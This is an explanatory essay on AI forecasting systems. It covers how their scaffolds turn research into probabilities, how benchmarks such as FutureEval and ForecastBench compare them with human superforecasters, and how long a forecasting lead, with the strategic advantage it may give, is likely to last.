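# Unequal access to superior AI forecasting and the strategic advantage it gives

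## AI forecasters and who can use them

Forecasting is estimating how likely an event is before anyone knows whether it will happen. A government forecasts when it judges whether a neighbour will attack, and investors forecast whenever they buy a share. Both act against rivals who have their own forecasts. What does a party gain if it can forecast better than everyone else, and should everyone have access to forecasts that good?

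Until recently, the best forecasts of political and economic events came from superforecasters, people whose track records are among the most accurate. They are rare and need days or weeks to answer a question. An AI forecaster uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to research a question about the future and answer with a probability. These systems now rival top human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant gap between the two. Anyone can buy answers from some of these systems, while investment firms run others for their own use.

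### From a question to a probability

In July 2026 the writer Scott Alexander used two AI forecasters to estimate the chances of a project, started by some Silicon Valley philanthropists, to end respiratory infections. Forecasters need a question with a definite answer, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. A system from the startup FutureSearch answered 7% after five minutes and listed 212 sources. A system from its competitor Preseen answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster put the chance at 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. This was only one question, and nobody can check the answer before 2040, but the agreement suggests that the AI systems were doing roughly what a skilled person would do.

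The user first supplies a question and its resolution criteria, the exact rule for deciding later whether the answer was yes. It matters, for instance, whether "half the colds" means half as many infections or half as many people infected. FutureSearch's *Forecast*, the manual for the company's public service, recommends copying a prediction market's rules word for word, because clauses that look like boilerplate often decide the outcome.

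The next step is to search for information. A base model, a general language model as its developer supplies it, has no information about events after its training data end, so a scaffold, the program around the base model, gives it access to the web or to news archives. In the trial on colds, FutureSearch's scaffold started three subagents (copies of a model that work on separate parts of the problem) and opened 16 websites within two minutes. By then it was researching whether homes could widely adopt a new standard for air cleaning.

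Many scaffolds also split the question into parts. For colds to fall by half, somebody has to find a remedy that works against more than 200 viruses, get it through trials and approval in time, persuade people to use it against a mild illness, and count colds well enough to show the drop. FutureSearch's explanation took this form, as a series of conditions that must all be met. If each of the four had a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 6%. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes one such scaffold's instructions to its agents. The first agent writes between one and five sub-questions. Other agents forecast them without knowing the main question, so each sub-question has to include its own background. The scaffold then uses their answers to help make the main forecast.

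A single run of this process is unreliable. It may miss a crucial article, use the wrong base rate (how often such things have happened before), or be far off by chance. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hedge fund Bridgewater deals with this problem. Several agents research the same question independently, and the system then combines their probabilities into one. A plain average does surprisingly well. Having a language model read and weigh all the forecasts was clearly less accurate than averaging them, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Giving a supervisor agent a narrower job did work. It looks for the points on which the forecasts disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and only then gives a probability.

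Language models give probabilities too close to 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may come out at 60%. As a final correction, Alur and colleagues use Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment that pushes probabilities away from 50%. In its simplest form, it raises the odds to a fixed power, which the developers fit to past forecasts and outcomes. With a power of 2, odds of 3 to 2 (60%) become 9 to 4 (69%), while 50% stays the same.

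Some systems use a different order. The scaffold in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) first derives a base probability from a simple quantitative model, then adjusts it factor by factor so a reader can check each adjustment. *LEAP* (2026) separates evidence gathering from prediction and computes the probability only once the evidence is complete.

### Scoring the answers

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question one takes the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all *n* questions:

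Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Suppose two forecasters answer the same three questions:

| Question | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in June? | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| Will the peace talks end in a treaty this year? | 70% | 40% | No |
| Will the strike close the port? | 20% | 10% | No |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.07 | |

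A's squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. B's are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.07. A did better on the central bank question but had a much worse average, because squaring gives a large error much more weight. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. B's forecasting lead over A on this set is 0.11, though three questions are far too few to trust that figure.

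The score also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is 85%, a forecaster who says 85% can expect a score of 0.1275, while one who hedges to 60% can expect a worse score of 0.19. The penalty for hedging is the square of the difference between the two probabilities.

Forecasters are calibrated if events to which they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that forecasts of 95% should therefore be wrong 5% of the time, so a single miss proves little. Only a long record can show calibration, and calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster skilled. If 30% of a set of events happen, someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one event from another, and gets a Brier score of 0.21. A good forecaster gives high probabilities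 to the events that will happen and low ones to the rest.

The differences between real systems are usually much smaller than the difference between A and B. On questions from ForecastBench, a standard test, Alur and colleagues' forecaster scored 0.123 without search. With the better of two search services, the score improved to 0.117 when the model wrote three queries in advance, and to 0.114 when it could choose each query based on the last result.

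### Five things that a rival may lack

Two parties that both have access to AI can still benefit unequally from its forecasts. A forecast's quality depends on the base model, the scaffold, the data and the computing power, and the forecast's value also depends on the ability to act on it. A party may have any of these without the others.

Only a handful of companies train the strongest base models, and most builders of AI forecasters rent them. The scaffold is a separate asset that can be used with different models. The one in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* improved the forecasts of several, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. Because the scaffold and the model are separate, the research group Epoch AI publishes scores in which one model can appear twice, once with FutureSearch's scaffold and once with the model developer's. Building a good scaffold doesn't require a large organisation.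 According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one man in Texas spent less than 150 hours building the program that won a leading forecasting tournament in September 2026.

Data are easier to keep from others. Mantic, a British startup, feeds its system specialised, paywalled datasets, and Bridgewater's system draws on an internal collection of news. The most exclusive data may be what users know about themselves. FutureSearch gives the example of a company asking how many subscribers it will have if it does not raise its price. Without any background, the system returned a range of 660 to 22,000. Two sentences on how many subscribers the company had, and how many joined and left each month, narrowed the range to between 1,900 and 2,480. These are the vendor's own figures, and a narrower range is not necessarily more accurate, but only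 the company could have supplied that background. Other valuable data are open to everyone. When Alur and colleagues gave their system the current prices on public prediction markets, where contracts pay out if an event happens, its Brier score on those questions improved from 0.085 to 0.075.

Computing power determines how many agents can work on a question and how many questions a holder can cover. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the matter, but he gives concrete examples. For one tournament question, Preseen's agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Some questions require far more computing power. To learn what an election result would cause, rather than just what would tend to accompany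 it, a forecaster may have to predict the outcome under many combinations of other circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations. No human team would attempt that many forecasts, but for an AI forecaster the main obstacle is the added cost of computing.

The ability to act is the least technical of the five. In another of FutureSearch's examples, a buyer wants a Melbourne house listed at $575,000. The system estimated a 55% chance that the seller would accept $566,000 with a 30-day settlement, and a 66% chance for $571,000. This helps only a buyer who has or can borrow the extra $5,000. De Neufville suspects that using forecasts will be harder than making them, because a decision-maker who has only a probability still doesn't know why the event is likely or what would change it.

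Publishing a forecast immediately offsets much of this inequality, because readers don't need their own model, scaffold or computing power. However, the forecast cannot include facts that only its readers know, and it does not change their ability to act.

### Useful and decisive advantages

The forecast gives the house buyer a useful advantage in one purchase, but other people can still buy houses. An advantage is decisive when it is so large and lasting that rivals can no longer stop whoever holds it from getting their way.

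In the strongest reading of that idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, reconstructs the view behind this definition, in which people, governments and computers compete with one another and a system with enough intelligence relative to the rest determines the fate of all. Whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends on the rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine that power's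 ability to threaten retaliation. A lead in forecasting improves its holder's estimates but does not remove the rival's missiles.

Even the atomic bomb is a disputed case of decisive advantage. In an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one member argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so it would have survived losing a few cities. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive lead, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to expect one from AI. If he is right, how quickly rivals notice a lead and respond matters as much as its size. A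 further member objected that a project need not outweigh the whole world economy if it is superior in the one part that counts, such as armed force. This is a reason to look at each area separately, since a lead that barely matters in one may be overwhelming in another.

### Why a secret forecast can be worth more

Economists call something a public good if one person's use does not use it up and nobody can be excluded from using it. A published forecast fits this definition. If a health institute posts the probability of a severe flu season, every hospital in the country can plan with it. A subscription forecast can serve just as many readers, but its seller can exclude people who do not pay.

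A forecast can also earn its holder money because others lack it. The economist Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out that such gains, which come from redistributing wealth, can make information worth acquiring privately even when it has no social use. Suppose next year is equally likely to be wet or dry. In a wet year, one factory produces goods worth $100 and a second produces nothing; in a dry year, the outputs are reversed. A claim on either factory's output then costs about $50. A trader who knows the year will be wet buys the claim on the first factory for $50, and it is worth $100 once everyone else knows too. The economy still produces $100 worth of goods, and the trader's $50 gain is the seller's loss. If the forecast had been public from the start, the claim would have cost $100 and nobody could have profited by buying it.

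Hirshleifer distinguished such foreknowledge, which time will reveal to everyone, from discovering something that might otherwise stay hidden. AI forecasts of events are foreknowledge, so keeping them secret helps the holder only until the event happens or a rival reaches the same conclusion. His result also depends on nobody being able to respond to the weather. If the owners could move machines to the factory that will need them, publishing the forecast would raise output, even though the trader would want to hide it. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) find the same tension in current financial-market policy, where some proposals would subsidise gathering information as a public good and others would tax the trading that exploits it. They consider the welfare effects of both largely unexplored.

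To assess a particular forecasting lead, an analyst first establishes how much better the forecasts are than the best ones rivals can get, who holds the lead, and for how long. The analyst then estimates how much advantage it gives in markets, diplomacy and war, and whether it concentrates power. The answers affect whether anyone should supply machine forecasts as a public good and what equal access among states would require.

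## Measuring how far the best forecaster is ahead

Measuring a forecaster's lead starts with finding out how good the forecasts available to its rivals are. A bank that forecasts far better than the average person has no lead if its competitors can buy equally good forecasts for a few dollars.

The size of the best forecaster's lead depends heavily on the choice of comparison. In August 2026, Scott Alexander gave rough scores to various forecasters in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His scale comes from a chart by the forecasting platform Metaculus and sets the older model GPT-4 at zero.

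| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% to every question | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI model without a special scaffold | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Best AI forecaster | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Prediction markets | 25 to 50 |
| World's best team in ideal conditions | 40 to 50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Alexander guessed some of these values, partly with the help of AI, so only their rough order deserves much trust. By these numbers, a firm with the best AI forecaster is 30 points ahead of the average person, but only 10 points ahead of a rival using an ordinary model and 5 points behind one that employs professionals.

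The forecasts a rival can get also depend on its time and money. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A rival that needs one answer by next month can hire the superforecasters, but if it needs a thousand answers by tomorrow, the best forecaster's lead should be measured against the best AI forecaster on sale.

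### What a fair test needs

The forecasters have to answer the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others. Alexander suggests that a good forecaster could be 99% sure that the United States won't bomb Canada in the next month, but perhaps only 90% sure that the best team in a sports league will beat the worst. If those probabilities are right, the forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.01 on questions like the Canada one and 0.09 on questions like the sports one. Someone who answered only the easier kind would look nine times better than an equally skilled forecaster who answered only the harder kind.

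The forecasters being compared also have to answer at the same time. A May forecast of a June election can draw on polls that nobody had in January.

Finally, forecasting systems should be tested on events that haven't happened yet. Developers often use past events because they can score the forecasts immediately, but the answers can leak into the test. The outcome may be in the base model's training data, or a search restricted to old articles may return a page that was updated later. Alur and colleagues' forecaster for Bridgewater scored 0.108 on ForecastBench questions that had already been resolved, slightly better than the superforecasters' median of 0.111. The team found leaks in 1.65% of its search results, which is a small share, but the difference in scores was also small. The team also ran a live test on 64 prediction-market questions, which it considered too few to show whether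 its system or the market was more accurate.

### Professionals against bots

FutureEval, Metaculus's series of tournaments for AI forecasters (which it calls bots), comes close to meeting all these conditions. Metaculus also puts some of the questions to ten Pros, people it selected for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring round, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions about events in the first months of 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The Pros answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

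Metaculus then compared the ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their results on questions the Pros had not answered. If it had used the questions both groups had answered, it would have picked some bots that were just lucky on those questions, and the team would have looked better than it was. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

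The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened. If the bots gave that outcome a probability *b* and the Pros gave it *p*, then

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson gives the average score for each round since 2024. The last column below converts each average into an equivalent for a single yes-or-no question, showing the probability the bots gave the correct answer if the Pros gave it 60%.

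| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability where Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the four rounds up to mid-2025, all but the fourth quarter of 2024. By spring 2026 the lead had nearly disappeared. The further change between spring and summer was not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

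The summer gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally good. If such errors follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, the p-value implies that the true gap could plausibly be as large as about six points in either direction. Where the Pros gave 60%, gaps in that range correspond to the bots giving anything from roughly 56% to 64%. If the true gap were 0.26 points, Metaculus would need roughly 1,200 times as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

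Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the top ten bots had been in 2024. The team's forecast was a median, which counts weak bots as much as strong ones. A rival who runs hundreds of mediocre AI forecasters therefore doesn't make up for lacking a few good ones.

Individual Pros still did well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places in a combined ranking, down from nine in the spring. Luck affects individual rankings more than the team comparison, because with so many entrants a few will rank too high or too low by chance.

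The result means that a party able to consult all ten top bots would forecast about as well as one able to consult ten Pros, at least on questions like these. FutureEval can't detect a better system if its owner, such as a hedge fund, never entered it.

### ForecastBench and Good Judgment's objections

The other main comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, uses superforecasters rather than Pros. It has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled with real-world figures, for example on share prices or armed conflicts. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and more often require judgment about one-off events.

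In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from the startup Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

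AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions two months earlier. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary list that covers only those questions. The Institute cautions that dataset questions involve looking up large amounts of data and working out base rates, which suits language models especially well. It considers market questions the better test of human-like skill.

The weak point of the comparison is the superforecasters' predictions, which the Institute last collected in 2024. The AI systems and the superforecasters have therefore answered entirely different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. A score of 0.10 on hard questions may count as better than 0.08 on easy ones. The adjustment depends on estimating difficulty correctly, and the Institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable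 over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch uses this gap as Good Judgment's main argument against claims that AI has caught up. He asks for a contest in which both sides have the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules, with enough questions for the result to be meaningful. He says that Good Judgment has invited the leading AI laboratories to hold one and that none has responded. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because clients come to it for human forecasts, though it is also building its own AI tools. Its complaint about the 2024 baseline is still sound, and the Institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

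Hatch also objects to treating Metaculus Pros as superforecasters. Good Judgment considers certifying people only after they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site, and it combines the forecasts of a diverse, trained group. The distinction matters if a rival can hire such a group, because an AI would then have to beat the group's forecasts. But Hatch doesn't say how much better a Good Judgment team is than ten Metaculus Pros. FutureEval already meets most of his other conditions, so its result is still a valid comparison with very good human forecasters, though perhaps not the best.

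Some superforecasters share the company's doubts about ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, they pointed out that developers can make several attempts while the human baseline stays fixed. Suppose 20 entries each have a 10% chance of ranking above the superforecasters by luck. If their luck were independent, the chance that at least one would rank above them is 88%. The real figure would be lower because entries that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together. Still, first place among many entries is weaker evidence than it appears.

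Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises doubts about the market questions themselves. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer both largely from sports statistics or climate data, so success on them says little about skill at forecasting wars or policy.

A more serious problem for measuring a lead, also raised in the same article, is that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices (1 would be a perfect correlation). A system that copies the price will be as accurate as the market, and may well match superforecasters, but it gives its owner no lead because rivals can read the price for free. To demonstrate a lead on market questions, a system would have to beat the price available when it answered. GPT-4.5 is an old model, and Good Judgment says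 that nobody has explored whether the current top systems also track market prices this closely. Until somebody does, matching superforecasters on these questions is poor evidence of an advantage over anyone who can look up a price.

### Wins over a few months

Developers can also enter their AI forecasters in open contests against people. The best known is the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. Hindustan Times reported that an AI won the summer Cup on 5 September and that other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would infect at least five people who had not been aboard.

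These results fit the trend in FutureEval, but they are less precise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says a season has about fifty questions, few enough that luck could strongly affect the results. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The scoring also rewards forecasters who stay closest to the right answer for longest, which probably helps a program that can check the news at any hour. De Neufville, whose employer Preseen competes in the Cup, compares such results to exhibition matches. But the winning bot was also leading a separate AI-only tournament at the time, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its success.

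A season of the Cup lasts four months, and most FutureEval questions have a similar horizon, but a finance ministry or a defence planner often needs to look years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting that far ahead. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

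In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that human superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't about as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, a lead of eight months. A government that has to build up fuel reserves or move troops may care more about those extra months of warning than about a difference in Brier scores. Four-month contests are too short to show whether any AI forecaster has a comparable lead over its competitors.

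A somewhat longer test is due to begin in early 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) invites AI agents to compete with people on roughly 35 questions that will have answers by the end of that year. Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question. With so few questions, only a large gap would be convincing, and many decisions depend on forecasts that look more than a year ahead.

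The contests also use mostly plain questions, such as whether a party will win an election. Someone choosing a policy usually needs a conditional forecast, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if that party won. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on plain ones. In November 2026, experts there believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new benchmark. A system could therefore match the best people in every published tournament and still do worse than them on the questions that matter most for decisions.

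### How much room is left

The largest possible lead depends on how predictable events are. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted, even a far more intelligent system could give its owner only a slight lead over a rival who hires them. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect that AI won't forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people because of irreducible error, the part of a forecast's error that no skill or data can remove.

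Daniel Reeves argues for a similar limit, citing a 2010 study he published with Goel and others. According to Astral Codex Ten, they compared prediction markets with simple statistical models for American football games and box office receipts. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller for football and 6% smaller for films. If thousands of people betting money could hardly improve on a simple formula, perhaps little more could be predicted.

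Alexander replies that a small percentage can hide a real improvement. One of the study's sports models used only which team was playing at home. Adding the teams' win-loss records reduced its error by 0.8 percentage points, and switching to the market's forecasts reduced it by another 0.4 points, half as much as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. For films, the simple model already used the number of screens and how often people had searched for the title, which account for most of the difference between a blockbuster and an obscure independent film.

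He also thinks sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated their analysis on games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. In those games, the market's typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the model that used win-loss records, so the market's advantage was still small.

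The better evidence for Alexander's view comes from outside sport. Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25. In the football data, the markets' score was 0.04 better than that. On Metaculus, where many questions are about geopolitics, the Pros' score was 0.13 better, which puts it at about 0.12. World events are evidently more predictable than football. But this doesn't show how much further forecasts could improve, and the dispute is over how much of the Pros' 0.12 anyone could ever remove.

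Alexander estimates a ceiling in three ways, each based on the size of a past improvement:

- **Markets over simple models.** If the best possible AI improves on top humans by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it reaches 56 on his scale.
- **Star teams over professionals.** Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, does better than ordinary superforecasters. Another improvement of that size leads to 65.
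- **Chess programs over grandmasters.** A top chess program can now give a human champion a handicap of 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three, which he equates with about three times the difference between a world champion and an average grandmaster. Three times the difference between Samotsvety and Metaculus Pros leads to a score of about 85.

The estimates for star teams and chess depend heavily on how good Samotsvety is. The team's own published record suggests a score of 50, but a reviewer told Alexander that 40 was more realistic. Professionals score 35, so using 40 cuts Samotsvety's lead over them from 15 points to 5 and lowers the star-team estimate from 65 to about 45. The chess estimate also falls, because it multiplies the same lead by three. Alexander accepts that chess is easier to master because every piece is visible and a program can practise against itself millions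 of times, but he uses it only to estimate how far the best humans fall short of perfect play.

He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. None of the three comparisons shows that it will, since each assumes that the next improvement will resemble an earlier one, but they do give a range of estimates. If 56 is right, the best AI can still improve a good deal on today's best, but much less than if 85 is right.

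### What a higher ceiling would mean in practice

To make the scores concrete, Alexander imagines a prediction market whose leading traders are somewhere between Metaculus Pros and Samotsvety in skill. The price stands at 50%, and the event later happens. On average, an AI with a score of 56 would have given the event a 54% chance, one with a score of 65 would have given it 56%, and one with a score of 85 would have given it 62%.

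The improvement from 50% to 54% is an average over all the events that happened, including those on which the AI was less confident than the market. The AI's disagreements with the market on individual questions are much larger than this 4-point average.

For example, a market might price 100 questions at 50%, while a better-informed forecaster gives 64% on half of them and 36% on the other half. If the forecaster is calibrated, 32 of the first 50 events happen and 18 of the other 50. Across the 50 events that happen, the forecaster's average forecast is (32 × 64% + 18 × 36%) / 50, or only about 54%, even though the forecaster disagrees with the market by 14 points on every question.

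The same holds for any calibrated forecaster. Let *q* be the forecast on a question and *V* the variance of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from the market's 50%. Suppose also that the market is right on average, so that half of the events happen. An event with forecast *q* happens with probability *q*, so higher forecasts count for more in the average over events that happen:

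Average forecast on events that happen = average of *q*² / average of *q* = (0.25 + *V*) / 0.5 = 0.5 + 2*V*

The square root of *V* is the typical disagreement with the market. *V* is also the average improvement in Brier score over the market. The market's 50% always scores 0.25, while a calibrated forecast of *q* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), which averages 0.25 − *V*.

| Ceiling on Alexander's scale | Average forecast on events that happen | *V*, equal to the Brier gain | Typical disagreement with the market |
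|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 0.02 | 14 points |
| 65 | 56% | 0.03 | 17 points |
| 85 | 62% | 0.06 | 24 points |

Even the lowest of these ceilings would allow a considerable lead. A company that thinks a new tariff has a 50% chance might wait, while one that knows the chance is 64% might move its orders to another country. But most of the uncertainty would remain. *V* would be 0.25 with perfect foresight, so a forecaster at the highest ceiling would remove about a quarter of the market's error on these questions, and one at the lowest 8%.

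The link between disagreement and accuracy also holds when the market price isn't 50%, and when the holder is compared with a rival instead of a market. If the holder's forecasts are calibrated and already use all the information in the rival's forecasts, the holder's lead in Brier score equals the average squared difference between the two sets of forecasts. A lead of 0.01 then means a typical disagreement of 10 percentage points.

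This gives a rough idea of how far the best AI forecasters are ahead of ordinary models now. Alexander estimates that the best AI forecaster scores 10 points higher on his scale than the best model without a special scaffold. If the traders in his example score about 40, his figures imply that this gap equals slightly more than 0.01 in Brier score. A user of the better system would therefore typically disagree with a user of the ordinary one by about 11 percentage points, and would be right more often than not about whether the other's forecast should be higher or lower.

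## Finding who holds a lead and how long it lasts

The owner of a more accurate AI forecaster keeps its lead only until rivals copy whatever makes it more accurate, so an analyst needs to find out what that is. A rival can write a similar scaffold within weeks, but it can't buy another state's classified reports.

### Scaffolds and training methods

Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Metaculus Cup after less than 150 hours of work, estimates that he spent only a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. According to Hindustan Times, he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Luck may have helped him, and the startups also spend money on things other than winning contests. But in the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, Metaculus found that seven of the ten best bot makers were hobbyists, including two of the top three.

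Hobbyists can do this because they rent most of the parts. GreeneiBot2, which won that round, runs several commercial news and search services in parallel, according to its developer's public description. It also takes screenshots of web pages that will settle the question, gives the results to language models, and combines several runs. Anyone can subscribe to the same services. Metaculus doesn't claim to know which part made the bot successful, but the choice of search service probably matters little. Eleven of Metaculus's own bots used the same model with different search setups, and chance could explain the differences in their scores. Instead of building a bot, a rival can download nostreambot, which came 11th of 173 and whose code is public.

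Scaffolds matter more than they used to. Metaculus enters plain bots, which give a news summary and a standard prompt to a single model. One won the first round of 2025, and another came second in the next. The best came tenth in autumn 2025, and in spring 2026 none reached the top ten. After surveying the developers who competed that autumn, Metaculus concluded that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models, the most capable ones available. A party that only rents the best model now misses out on accuracy that a hobbyist can get by adding a scaffold.

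Companies keep some of their methods secret. FutureSearch, for example, doesn't disclose how it turns research into a probability. But its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that more than 80% of forecasting is good research and reasoning about the present, which ordinary models now do much better than a year ago. In April, FutureSearch also published a paper on what its forecaster did better than a research agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent often missed politicians' motives, such as a president's need to get a bill passed before a conference. A competitor who reads the paper learns what to fix without seeing FutureSearch's code.

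A rival can also train a model specifically to forecast, using a public method. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, started from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters). They gave about 248,000 news articles to a language model, which wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. A second model discarded unclear questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. Of about 745,000 questions, 52,183 remained.

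The small model then practised on these questions by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. For each question it gave a guess and a probability *q* that the guess was right:

Reward for a right guess = 2 − (1 − *q*)²

Reward for a wrong guess = −*q*²

A right guess always scores at least 1, which encourages guessing even when the model is unsure. When the team rewarded only the Brier-style part of the formula, the model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions, compared with about 4% under the full formula. Cleaning the training questions was just as important. The model got worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 uncleaned questions but improved after training on 10,000 cleaned ones.

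The team tested OpenForecaster8B on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size. It was right more often than the larger Qwen3-235B, but slightly less often than some other large models. On Metaculus questions, it remained behind a few of them. The comparison was with general models whose training data ended before May 2025, not with superforecasters or the best commercial systems. Chandak and colleagues released the model, the code and the questions, and the same training raised the accuracy of a small Llama model by 25 percentage points. The recipe therefore saves a rival much of the work of catching up with the best AI forecaster, though it isn't enough to close the gap.

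The work of Chandak and colleagues also makes private records of past forecasts less valuable. A company could train its system on thousands of its old forecasts, but they needed only old news to train theirs. Startups also improve their bots by changing the instructions and checking, on a snapshot of past data, whether the bot would have forecast better. They and any rival with an archive of past data can repeat this test on the same questions as often as they like.

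FutureSearch is trying to let each new forecast draw on the ones it has already stored. A forecast of the oil price, for example, could use an earlier one about a blockade. If this works, the company with the most forecasts will improve fastest. But Schwarz puts the cost of a frontier forecast at a dollar or two, so a rival could produce 100,000 of them for $100,000 to $200,000. The rival couldn't reproduce forecasts that depend on what clients revealed about themselves.

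### Data and computing power

Mantic's paywalled datasets give it an advantage, and how long that lasts depends on who else can license them. If the publishers sell to anyone, a rival can get the same data by paying for a licence. An exclusive licence could protect the lead for years. Preseen is making its own data by scoring news pundits' track records to decide which pundits its system should rely on. Competitors could do the same with old columns, though it would take some time.

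There is little evidence on how much special data help. Mantic's bot came fourth in the spring round with an average of 16.0 points, behind two hobbyists' bots with 18.9 and 16.9. The margins of error overlap, so we can't tell from this result whether Mantic's data give it an advantage. FutureEval's questions are also mostly about events that newspapers cover, and specialised data may help more with questions about shipping volumes or crop yields.

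Even ordinary news is becoming harder to get. Chandak and colleagues could not use Reuters or the Associated Press because both had barred automated collection, even by the free archive Common Crawl. If more outlets do the same, companies that can pay for news will have an advantage over those that rely on free archives.

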